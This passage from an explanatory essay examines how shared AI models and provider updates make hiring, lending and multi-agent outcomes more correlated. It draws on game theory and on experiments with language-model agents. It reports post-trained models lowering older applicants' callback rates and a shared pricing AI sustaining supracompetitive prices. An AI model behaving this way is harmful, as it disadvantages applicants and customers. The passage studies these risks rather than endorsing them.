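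The models also don't account for all the similarity in decisions at pymetrics, because the company stored each person's game results and reused them for applications in the next 330 days. One poor set of results could count against someone for most of a year. Only 42 models were used by more than one employer, and very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two of them. The study is therefore better evidence about related models from one supplier than about exact copies.

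Language models from separate developers can also become more alike through training. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other applicant. Post-training raised the share of applicants excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had decided by an independent coin toss, the share would have been about 1%.

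Better judgement may account for much of the rise. After post-training, the models' choices depended more on how well an applicant's skills, degree and past job titles fitted the vacancy. But post-training also lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, with declines in eight of the ten models. Afterwards, the excluded share was 20.1% for people over 45 and 14.5% for people under 35. Those eight models shifted in the same direction even though their developers did not share a model, presumably because the developers use similar data and methods. Such a shift would reach deployed agents as each developer released its new model, rather than all at once.

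### The critics' case

Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 theorem, has since argued that the worry about monoculture is overstated. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even when every firm uses the same ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by all, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list.

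They find no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to exclude a particular race or gender more often either. A single biased algorithm could do so, but separate algorithms can also leave a person jobless even if every one ranks that person second, because each firm may have a different favourite. Which system is worse for a group depends on the algorithms' biases. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to inspect.

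Kim and colleagues' research partly supports this view. In their second simulation, 60 applicants competed for jobs at 30 firms with one opening each, so half the applicants would be left without a job under any system. When all the firms used one model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because they could choose among many offers. The firms did worse, as the theorem would suggest, and were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

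The argument from fixed places is convincing for jobs but doesn't apply to every decision. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would be hired if the firms used separate algorithms. They regard lending as roughly like hiring, because lenders have a fixed amount to lend. But many tasks companies might give to agents, such as approving refunds or flagging suspicious payments, have no quota. If every payment company flags the same honest customer, no other customer is approved instead. Hedden and Raghavan also note that even in hiring, firms that all pursue the same few candidates may fail to fill their jobs.

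They also consider whether a shared algorithm takes away people's power to improve their own prospects, and conclude that the effects are mixed. Under separate algorithms, a rejected applicant can try elsewhere and may get a different result, but this favours people with the time and money to make more attempts. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, when firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. When firms shared a model, that person was only about twice as likely. A single algorithm also gives everyone the same target to game, though under separate algorithms an applicant could choose one firm's algorithm and game that.

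Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Separate algorithms bring more independent evidence to a market and are more likely to give an overlooked candidate a chance. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate rankings hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate ranking. Firms that shared an average of all the separate rankings did best, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt anyone could build such an average cheaply. They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people the common algorithm misses.

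### What an update could change

An update can change who goes without, even if the number of people who do is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan give an example with two firms and three candidates. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C, and B goes without. If both rankings reverse, B still goes without. With a shared ranking, any change in who comes last changes who is left jobless. Hedden and Raghavan count this in favour of sharing, because people who improve can move up. But a provider's retraining would affect a shared ranking just as directly as a candidate's new qualification would.

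Suppose an update to the three lenders' shared model leaves the rejection rate at 20% but replaces a quarter of the rejected applicants with others. Out of 10,000 applicants, 500 whom all three lenders would have accepted the day before are now rejected by all three, and another 500 can now borrow from any of them. If the lenders used independent models and only one model changed this way, about 20 people would newly face rejection by all three. The homogenization ratio, like pairwise correlation, would not reveal the shared model's update, because it would be 25 both before and after.

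None of these audits followed a shared model through an update, so we can only infer from how sharing works that an update can change who is rejected everywhere on the same day. The closest measurement comes from Toups and colleagues, who compared yearly versions of rival products. On a set of 12,000 texts, Amazon's sentiment product classified about 300 more correctly in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 texts that all three products had got wrong, but it began to fail on 78 others that both rivals got wrong. The number of texts that all three failed on therefore stayed the same, but 78 of them were new. An update to a model behind all three products could have changed many more of these shared failures.

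Updates can also make a model stricter or more lenient towards everyone. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes an audit of five version changes in language models that grade essays. All five changed how severely the model marked, and the size and direction of the change varied even between successive versions from one provider. If an update made a model stricter, colleges that used it and kept their pass marks could all start failing the same borderline essays at once, although the audit didn't test this.

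Before releasing an update, a provider or vendor could run the old and new versions of a shared model on the same past applicants and count how many people accepted by at least one employer under the old version would be rejected by all of them under the new one. pymetrics was able to rescore its applicants on hundreds of models because the same game results always produce the same score. A language model's answers vary, so each case would need several runs. A single employer couldn't do this for the whole market, because it sees only its own applicants and doesn't know which other firms use the same model.

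## Why one change in many players can break an equilibrium

When agents trade, negotiate or share work, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. This makes them less independent than employers and lenders, who can judge an applicant without knowing what other employers and lenders have decided. If an update changes how the agents on one model act, it can give every other agent a reason to respond. Those responses can cancel the original change or spread it to agents on other models.

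### Which departures an equilibrium can survive

An equilibrium in the usual sense, or *Nash equilibrium*, only requires that no player can gain by switching alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example that breaks when two players switch together. Each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, everyone gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two each get 2 and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, nobody gets anything. A player who switches to 1 alone gets nothing, so everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, but any two players who switch together double their payoffs.

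In a *strong equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann defined in 1959, no group of any size can change strategies in a way that makes all its members better off. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) call an equilibrium *k-resilient* if no group of up to k players can do so. They think a limit on group size is often reasonable because "it is hard to coordinate a large coalition". That reason doesn't apply to agents on a shared model, since a provider can change ten thousand of them at once without consulting any of their deployers.

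Abraham and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which no joint departure benefits any member of the group. They were thinking of cases where one player controls the others, for instance by hijacking many computers in a network. Someone who broke into a provider's systems to make money from its agents' trades would be in much the same position as that player.

Most updates are not attempts to profit from a game, so a test that considers only profitable departures leaves them out. In Reinhard Selten's 1975 *trembling-hand* equilibrium, each player occasionally takes a wrong action by accident, and the equilibrium strategies must still be best responses when these slips are very rare. But the slips are independent, so in a large population only a small fraction of players slip at the same time.

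Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced the concept of *t-immunity* in 2006. An equilibrium is t-immune if, no matter what any t players do, the others are no worse off. Halpern illustrates this with a group of bargainers who each get 2 if they all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group can gain by leaving, so the equilibrium is k-resilient for every k, but it isn't even 1-immune.

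Immunity covers a shared update because it allows for many players changing their behavior for no good reason. It is very demanding, since the remaining players must be safe from anything that any t players could do. Halpern notes that equilibria that are both resilient and immune often don't exist, though a trusted mediator can make them possible.

*Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) has a more practical version, which allows for losses to the remaining players up to a set amount and can be used to test one particular group. Testing particular groups saves a lot of work. 100 agents can form about 10²⁸ different groups of 40, but if three providers serve all the agents, sorting them by provider gives only three groups.

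Even this version measures only how much the other players lose when the change happens. The arrangement lasts only if those players still want to keep to it. Abraham and colleagues credit Eliaz (2002) with a test for this, *fault tolerance*, which requires each remaining player's strategy to be a best response no matter what up to t other players do.

### A stag hunt among 100 agents

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs each round. An agent that hunts stag gets 4 if its partner also hunts stag and 0 if its partner hunts hare. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever its partner does. In the packaging trade, hunting stag might mean planning production around a partner's promised orders, and hunting hare might mean keeping a costly reserve.

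If a share x of the agents hunt stag, hunting stag yields 4x on average (ignoring that no agent meets itself). Hunting hare always yields 3, so the tipping point is x = 75%. Stag is the better choice above it and hare is better below it. The game therefore has two stable equilibria, one where everyone hunts stag and gets 4 and one where everyone hunts hare and gets 3.

Stag hunting does well on most of the tests above. No agent or group can gain by abandoning it, because 4 is the highest payoff in the game, and stag remains the best choice when agents make rare, independent slips. It narrowly fails the immunity test, since each agent that switches to hare lowers every remaining stag hunter's payoff by about 0.04 a round. It is fault-tolerant until about a quarter of the agents have switched.

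Now suppose each agent mistakenly hunts hare in 1% of rounds, independently of the others. On average, one agent errs per round. Stag hunting falls below 75% only if more than 25 agents err in the same round, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. At one round per second, the expected wait for such a round is tens of billions of times the age of the universe.

Suppose instead that 40 of the agents run on one model, and each round there is a 1% chance that an update switches all 40 to hunting hare. Each of the 40 errs as often as before, but now all at the same time. After a switch, only 60% of agents hunt stag, so hunting stag has an expected payoff of 2.4 and the other 60 agents do better by switching to hare too. Stag hunting now has a 1% chance of collapsing each round.

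Updating a model that serves 20 agents can't end stag hunting by itself. If all 20 switch, 80% of agents still hunt stag, which yields 3.2. But the update removes most of the safety margin. Until those 20 switch back, six simultaneous mistakes among the other 80 agents are enough to end stag hunting, and the chance of that is about 1 in 6,000 per round.

Real updates seldom flip an agent's behavior completely. If a model runs a share s of the agents and an update lowers their average rate of stag hunting by d, the overall rate falls by s × d. The convention survives while this fall stays below 25 percentage points. If the model has a 40% share, the update would have to lower its agents' rate by more than 62.5 points to break the convention.

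Withdrawing the update may not bring stag hunting back. Suppose that after the 40 agents switch to hare, a tenth of the remaining stag hunters also switch each day. After five days, about 35 of the original 60 remain. If the provider then restores the old model, its 40 agents bring the total to just over 75, and stag hunting recovers. If it restores the model after six days, only about 32 remain, the total is about 72, and even the restored agents would do better hunting hare. The one-tenth rate is invented, but delays of this length are realistic. OpenAI took four or five days to withdraw the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic took nearly five weeks to restore Claude Code's default reasoning effort.

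### Mistakes that happen together

Economists use random mistakes to predict which of several equilibria a population will settle on. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a finite population that moves toward whichever strategy has been doing better, while individual players sometimes change strategy at random. Peyton Young published a related theory the same year. These mistakes never stop, so no equilibrium lasts forever. When there are two equilibria and mistakes are extremely rare, the population spends most of its time in the one that takes more mistakes to leave, which theorists call *stochastically stable*.

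Among the 100 agents, 26 simultaneous mistakes are enough to end stag hunting, while ending hare hunting takes about 75. Hare is therefore stochastically stable, although everyone earns less from it. If agents make mistakes independently at a rate of 1%, this stability has no practical importance, because a population that starts out hunting stag will effectively never stop.

Stag hunting among 100 agents that share three models can be as fragile as it is in a population of three. Suppose the models run nearly equal numbers of agents, and all the agents on a model occasionally switch strategies together. One model switching is enough to end stag hunting, but all three must switch to restore it, because two models run only about 67 agents. The same counts appear in *Stochastic stability in three-player games* for a stag hunt that three players play together. In a population of just three,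 one mistake ends stag hunting and three restore it, so hare is stochastically stable, whereas stag is stochastically stable in a large enough population.

If all 100 agents run on one model, a single flip is enough to move the population in either direction, so counting mistakes no longer favours hare. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) describes a more general model in which a group of players may move at each step and can make a mistake together. Since the group may include everyone, one joint mistake can take the population from any stable outcome to any other. The group in that paper changes from step to step, however, while a provider always moves the agents that use its model.

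*Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton 2008) also allows joint moves, but gives profitable ones more weight than an individual's unprofitable mistakes. In two-player games, this favours the more efficient equilibrium, which here is stag. This reasoning suits people who can agree to make a change that benefits them all, but not an accidental update, which is as likely to move agents to a worse outcome as to a better one.

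*Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) studies aggregate shocks, which change the payoff to everyone who uses a certain strategy, as a new law or a fall in demand might. Unlike individual changes of strategy, these shocks do not average out in a large population. With two players and two strategies, Cabrales's model selects the same equilibria as that of Mailath and colleagues. With more players, the two models can select different equilibria. In one of his examples, their model selects an equilibrium that is worse for everyone, while his selects a better one if there are enough players.

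These results also depend on how players learn. According to a review of Fudenberg and Harris's *Evolutionary dynamics with aggregate shocks*, a 1992 paper that Cabrales builds on, very small shocks and mutations lead to the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a two-strategy game, this is the equilibrium whose strategy does better against a partner equally likely to choose either strategy. In the stag hunt it is hare, which has an average payoff of 3 against such a partner, compared with 2 for stag. But the review adds that a different learning process can change the result. In *Imitation dynamics with payoff shocks* (2016), players copy successful strategies. If they start close enough to an equilibrium where each player would strictly lose by departing, they stay near it however large the shocks are.

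That last result gives no reassurance about updates, because an update differs from a payoff shock. After a payoff shock, players can look at the new payoffs and decide whether to change. An update changes what the agents do even though the payoffs stay the same, and it can move them far from the equilibrium in one step.

### Conventions and crowded roads

In a stag hunt, the risk rises with the share of agents that switch to hare. A pure convention is different, because players only need to do the same thing and don't care which. Suppose agents exchange orders in one of two message formats, and an update switches a share s of them from the old format to the new one. A meeting fails if exactly one of the two agents has switched. There are two ways for this to happen, each with probability s(1−s), so the share of meetings that fail is

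mismatches = 2s(1−s)

If a share s of agents switches to a new convention and agents meet in random pairs, a meeting fails when one agent has switched and the other hasn't, which happens in 2s(1 − s) of meetings. This is 32% when s is 0.2, 50% when s is 0.5, and 32% again when s is 0.8. If every agent switches, no meeting fails. A provider that serves the whole market could therefore change the convention overnight without disruption, while one that serves half of it would cause the most disruption.

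The other agents' responses also depend on s, the share of agents that have switched. If fewer than half have switched, the old format is still the better choice, and deployers of the updated agents have a reason to restore it. Above one half, everyone else has a reason to adopt the new format. Experimenters have also tipped groups of language-model agents from one convention to another. Near one half, where mismatches are most common, they may also last longest, because neither side has much reason to switch. A slow rollout doesn't prevent mismatches either. If a provider that serves everyone switches its agents at a steady pace, s passes through every value from 0 to 1, and on average a third of meetings fail during the rollout.

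In a congestion game, players do better if they spread out. Suppose 100 delivery vans use agents to choose between two roads, and a trip on either road takes 20 minutes plus half a minute for each van on it. If 50 vans take each road, every trip takes 45 minutes. Now suppose an update sends every van whose agent runs on one particular model down the same road, while the other vans at first still split equally.

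| Share of vans on the updated model | Average trip just after the update | Average trip once the others adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 40% | 49 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 80% | 61 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 100% | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |

The 40% share that ends stag hunting does only temporary damage here. Vans on other models save time by taking the emptier road, which evens out the traffic. They can even it out completely as long as the updated model serves no more than half the vans. In the stag hunt, the other agents protect themselves by joining the change, which adds to the damage. Whether other agents gain by copying the updated ones or by avoiding them therefore matters as much as the model's share.

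When one model routes every van, no other drivers are left to restore the balance between the two roads. If its agents all read the same traffic report and respond in the same way, they will crowd onto one road today, read that it was slow, and crowd onto the other tomorrow. Every day, each trip takes 70 minutes, even though each agent is sensibly avoiding the previous day's jam.

### Cooperation that depends on reading signals

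Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheats. The harshest such strategy is the *grim trigger*, in which each agent cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. Let R be what each agent gets per round when both cooperate, T what an agent gets by cheating a cooperative partner, and P what each gets when neither cooperates. Agents value a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

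Cooperating forever is worth R/(1−δ). Cheating is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1−δ) in total. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5.

This assumes that each agent can see what its partner did. In practice an agent has to work it out from evidence such as late deliveries or unusual invoices, and an update can change how it reads that evidence. Suppose both agents use the same model to read the same records, and the model mistakes an honest round for cheating with probability q. Cooperation then ends even though neither agent cheated. If the model always recognises real cheating, the condition becomes

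δ(1−q) ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

False alarms have the same effect as impatience, because they make future cooperation less certain. With δ = 0.9 and the payoffs above, cooperation is an equilibrium as long as q is at most 44%.

Cooperation can break down in practice well before the equilibrium condition fails. When q is 1%, about 90% of pairs are still cooperating after ten rounds. If an update raises q to 20%, only 11% are still cooperating by then, even though no agent would have gained by cheating. Withdrawing the update doesn't help the pairs that have already split up, because agents playing grim trigger never resume cooperating after a defection.

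*Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) studies groups whose members cooperate only if enough of the others do. Each strategy is stable only below a critical error rate, and that rate is lower for strategies that require more cooperation. An update that made all the agents more error-prone could therefore end cooperation under stricter strategies while leaving it intact under more tolerant ones.

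An update can also make agents too forgiving. If the model raises no false alarms but misses some cheating, cooperation in the example is an equilibrium only if the model catches at least 11% of cheating. A more agreeable model that accepted nearly every excuse could catch less than that, and agents would then gain by cheating. The change would have no visible effect until someone began to cheat.

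### When a shared change helps

If a population is stuck in a bad equilibrium, no agent can improve things alone, but a large enough joint change can. Suppose all 100 agents hunt hare. An agent that tries stag alone gets 0. An update that moves 80 of them to stag makes stag worth 3.2, more than hare, so the other 20 have a reason to follow. Everyone then gets 4, and no agent gains by switching back alone. If a model serves between a quarter and three quarters of the agents, an update to it could end stag hunting but could not restore it.

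A joint move to cooperation is harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by cheating, whatever the partner does. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) treats agents that are certain to choose alike as a single player. With the payoffs above, two such agents should cooperate in a single meeting, because they can only get 3 each or 1 each.

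The argument weakens when only some agents share the model. Suppose everyone in a population cheats, and then an update makes the 40% of agents that share a model always cooperate. A cooperator whose partner cheats gets 0. The updated agents meet each other 40% of the time, so their average payoff rises from 1 to 1.2, but the agents that still cheat now average 2.6. Any deployer of the updated model would gain by switching to a different one, and if enough of them did, the improvement would disappear.

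A change that some players see as a repair can harm others. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* models two sellers that take pricing advice from one AI, which its provider retrains on the results. If the AI's advice closely enough follows its underlying tendency to recommend high prices, both competitive and high prices are stable, and the initial strength of that tendency determines which results. An update that weakened the tendency far enough could bring both sellers' prices down together, which would help their customers but reduce the sellers' profits.

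### The Symmetry Trap

The examples so far start from an equilibrium and then disturb it. *The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that identical agents may never reach a good equilibrium. Its main theorem is about *anti-coordination* games, where players do better by acting differently from one another.

A standard example is hawk-dove, in which two agents compete for something worth 4. Two doves share it and get 2 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, who gets 0. Two hawks fight and get −2 each. The game has two equilibria in which one agent plays hawk and the other dove, and together they get 4. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent plays hawk half the time and fights reduce their combined payoff to 2 on average.

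Suppose each agent learns by repeatedly adjusting its probability of playing hawk in the direction that raises its expected payoff. If the other agent plays hawk with probability p, the expected payoff from hawk is 2 − 4p higher than from dove. An agent therefore plays hawk more often if p is below one half and less often if p is above it. Two agents that start with the same probability always make the same adjustment, so their probabilities stay equal and settle at one half, the inefficient equilibrium.

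If the two agents start slightly apart, playing hawk with probabilities of, say, 0.51 and 0.49, the gap between them widens. The first becomes more hawkish because its partner plays hawk slightly less than half the time, and the second becomes less hawkish, until one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. Karuturi and colleagues prove that, in symmetric anti-coordination games generally, identically initialised agents converge to the symmetric mixed equilibrium, although it is unstable as soon as the agents differ. They also derive a threshold of diversity that agents must exceed to escape this equilibrium. In the simple version here, any difference is enough, given time, so the threshold must come from other features of their model.

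According to *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021), it is well known that a single population playing hawk-dove converges to the mixed equilibrium whenever the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. The paper also mentions an old solution, the "bourgeois" strategy, in which a player is a hawk in one role and a dove in the other. Two agents with the same strategy can avoid fighting this way, as long as each can tell which role it has. For example, both could be instructed to give way to whoever arrived first.

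The theorem applies only to agents that start identical, learn from the game by following gradients, and have nothing to tell them apart. Deployed language models rarely meet these conditions. Their weights usually don't change while they interact, and their instructions, memories and roles differ. Even copies that learned during play would probably become different if each learned from its own random moves. The theorem fits better when a provider trains a single policy through self-play, with no information about roles.

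Karuturi and colleagues report that experiments with simple learning agents, language models in repeated hawk-dove, and firms in Cournot competition support the theory. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. This game is a puzzling test of a trap in which identical agents miss a better equilibrium, because *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (2020) proves that a Cournot game has exactly one equilibrium under standard assumptions. If those assumptions hold, identical firms have no better equilibrium to miss, and any loss of welfare must have another cause.

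Deployed language models face a simpler problem that doesn't require any learning. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that a deterministic algorithm gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. Two users who give it the same input will therefore always match, which is the best outcome in a game that rewards matching and the worst in one that rewards differing. In hawk-dove, two copies that both always played hawk would get −2 each, compared with an average of 1 each in the mixed equilibrium. Reliable randomising or sufficiently different inputs would solve this, but language models are not very good at randomising. When Ballestero and colleagues asked pairs of copies to give different answers to open questions, such as naming a city, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people.

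Acting alike sometimes does little harm. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), ten robots each choose one of three actions. They get a payoff of 1 if they all choose the first, and very slightly more if exactly one chooses the second and the other nine choose the third. Robots that must follow the same strategy can't reliably have exactly one of them choose the second action, so they do best by all choosing the first. The paper proves that this strategy is stable even against small changes that several robots make together. The robots lose almost nothing by being identical, whereas the hawk-dove agents lose half their combined payoff.

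The Symmetry Trap suggests how an update could undo an efficient arrangement. Ballestero and colleagues describe two firms whose AI agents screen applicants by reading either their CVs or their letters. If the agents read different documents, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same one. If the agents had settled into reading different documents and an update then gave both a strong preference for CVs, each agent would be as accurate as before, but a smaller share of each firm's hires would be highly productive. The division of work might well survive the update if each agent's choice of document came from its deployer's instructions or its own memory, but nothing would preserve it if the choice came from small random differences in how the old model responded.

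## Experiments with language-model agents in games

Whether an update upsets an arrangement between agents depends partly on how they act when each agent's result is affected by the others' choices. Researchers have studied this by having language models play simple games. In most of these experiments the models stay fixed, so the results show how alike the agents are and how they respond to each other. A few experiments compare one version of a model with the next, which comes closer to showing what an update would do.

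### Matching and differing

Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. In the *picking* treatment, any valid answer would do. In the *coordination* treatment, players earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the *divergence* treatment only if they gave a different one. Each person took part in one treatment, while each model answered every question 50 times in all three. The table gives the share of pairs whose answers matched.

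| Treatment | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the picking treatment *primary monoculture*, because players have no reason to match. They call the adjustment players make when matching or differing is rewarded *strategic monoculture*. Copies of one model matched 14 percentage points more often when rewarded for matching, and 31 points less often when rewarded for differing. The models did more than repeat their favourite answers, since the number 1 made up only 5.8% of answers in the picking treatment but 78.8% when they had to match a partner.

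The experiment doesn't fully separate the two kinds of similarity, because the prompts told models to think thoroughly only in the two treatments with rewards. When Ballestero and colleagues reran the picking treatment with that instruction added, copies matched 45% of the time instead of 57%, though two of the 16 models were no longer available. Against this lower baseline, the models respond more to a reward for matching and less to a reward for differing. The 12-point drop also shows that a small change to the prompt can change how similar agents are.

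Copies of a model were bad at giving different answers, even though their written reasoning was mostly sensible. They usually discussed choosing something obscure, but two copies that reason alike can arrive at the same obscure answer. They had plenty of answers to choose from. When the researchers asked each model to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time.

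In the paper's hiring example, both firms make better hires when one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters. Half of the applicants are highly productive, and the two firms together hire half of all applicants. If both agents read CVs, the firms hire the top half on one noisy score. If the agents read different documents, each applicant has two separate chances to pass, so more applicants would pass any given cutoff. The firms can therefore set a higher cutoff and still fill their jobs, and the people they hire are more productive on average.

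The experiments also tested several ways to make agents less alike. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, reduced matching in all three treatments, and lowering it increased matching. Even at the highest setting, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing. Asking models to play people of various ages, jobs and backgrounds made copies of the same model behave somewhat more like the human players. But among pairs of different models, these personas didn't help with differing and made matching harder.

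These figures give a rough estimate of what happens when only some agents move to a new model. If agents rewarded for matching succeed 72% of the time with agents on their own model and 52% of the time with agents on the other, the success rate falls to 62% when half of the agents have moved, because half of all meetings are then mixed. It returns to 72% once everyone has moved. In a game that rewards differing, the half-finished move would help by cutting matches from 27% to about 18%. Both effects are probably smaller in practice, since a new version should resemble its predecessor more than it resembles a rival's model.

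Copies of a new model can also be much better or worse at choosing differently from one another. When rewarded for choosing differently, copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched 42% of the time, while copies of the later Gemini 2.5 Pro matched only 12% of the time. In the picking treatment their rates were close, at 66% and 61%, so a test without rewards would have shown little of this difference. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the newer version, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasons step by step before it answers.

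### A training step that makes errors more alike

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had published versions from successive stages of training, to isolate what made the models more or less alike. Comparing commercial models can't isolate this because they differ in so many ways.

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer proves correct, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Begin and colleagues set up markets of ten agents, all running on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. The agents bet on questions with one true and one false answer, drawn from a benchmark of common misconceptions, and could see the current price before they bet. Agents told to bet on the truth had an error correlation of 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent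 forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone (70.2%). Markets with 40 agents did no better either.

Some of this correlation could have come from imitation, since each agent saw a price that earlier bets had moved. But when copies of the same model answered separately, without seeing a market price, their errors still had a correlation of 0.59, so most of the similarity came from the shared model. The correlation between different models was 0.40.

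A high correlation between copies mostly means that the model is consistent. Copies of a model that always gave the same answer to the same question would have a correlation of 1, however accurate the model was. Begin and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44.

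The main comparison is between models before and after *preference optimization*, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. In Tulu 3, a family of models from the research institute AllenAI, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a large one. In a group of ten agents, the effective number of independent agents falls from about 1.7 to 1.2 with the small model and from 1.9 to 1.3 with the large one.

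A second comparison, using models from Princeton, gave a larger increase of 0.46, from 0.18 to 0.64. It is weaker evidence because the model was right only 54.3% of the time before preference optimization, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that is nearly guessing makes errors largely at random, so its copies rarely err together. Almost any training that made its answers more consistent would produce a large increase. The paper's main text describes the result as partly inflated, but the appendix describes it as unaffected because both versions started from identical weights. Identical weights rule out other differences in training, but they don't correct for the low initial accuracy, so the main text is right to be cautious.

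The Tulu comparison is good evidence that preference optimization, which a provider might include in an update, can make agents more alike. But it concerns only the pairwise correlation ρ, and doesn't show how far the agents' average behavior would move or whether a market would suffer. Preference optimization also raised the large Tulu model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, and a market could easily do better with more accurate forecasters even if they were more alike. Begin and colleagues compared the models' errors before and after preference optimization, but did not compare markets run on the two versions.

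### Conventions and committed minorities

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) let agents build up a shared history that an update could disturb, unlike the experiments described so far. In groups of 24 agents, two at a time each chose one of ten letters. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and the prompt didn't tell it that it belonged to a group.

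All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. With every model, groups settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 did so about as quickly. The agents kept to a convention because they repeated what had worked. In one set of tests, agents whose first choice had matched their partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time, and those whose first choice had not matched switched 97.3% of the time.

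Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference on their first move. The bias appeared once agents had a history. In a version with two letters, M and Q, agents with a certain mixed history chose M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in that history, agents chose Q only 45% of the time. A provider that tested an updated model one agent at a time, with empty memories, could therefore find no bias and still release a model whose agents form a different convention.

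Critics have argued that such results could come from the models' training data, and that it is trivial for an agent to keep choosing a word that has succeeded. The experimenters answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they deliberately used a standard game to compare language models with people and with theory. They add that the objection doesn't explain the collective bias or the way small minorities overturned conventions. If the models did recognise the game, though, agents might settle less readily on conventions in an unfamiliar task.

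To test how stable a convention was, Ashery and colleagues waited until every agent's memory contained only successes with it. They then introduced a *committed minority*, agents that always used a different name. The whole group adopted the minority's name if the minority reached a critical size, and stayed mixed otherwise. The critical size varied with the model and the names, and groups were harder to move off a name they tended to choose anyway. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% from experiments with people and a range of 10% to 40% from theoretical models.

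The committed agents overturned conventions partly because they kept using the same name after every failure. Updated agents usually still adapt, so an update that reached a quarter of the agents would not necessarily have the same effect. If a new model is slightly biased toward Q, but its agents remember five successful meetings in which everyone chose M, they would probably keep choosing M, and the update would have no visible effect on the convention.

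Some updates would make agents much more like the committed agents. If a provider added an instruction to its system prompt to write every order in a new format, the agents might keep using that format even when their partners rejected it. The effect would then depend on how many agents received the instruction. A provider whose model ran 40% of the agents could exceed a 25% threshold by changing the prompt for all of them, but changing it only in a product that accounted for a quarter of its agents would reach just 10% of the total.

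An update could also destroy a convention by removing the memories that support it. Providers can cause this kind of loss by accident, as when a fault made Claude Code delete its earlier reasoning at every turn. In the naming game, the convention exists only in the agents' records of past meetings. Agents that lost those records would have to start again and might settle on a different letter. Ashery and colleagues did not test lost memories or changed models, so these are predictions based on how the agents behaved in the original game.

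### Traders that seldom copy each other

Financial regulators worry that AI traders will follow one another. Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026) by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

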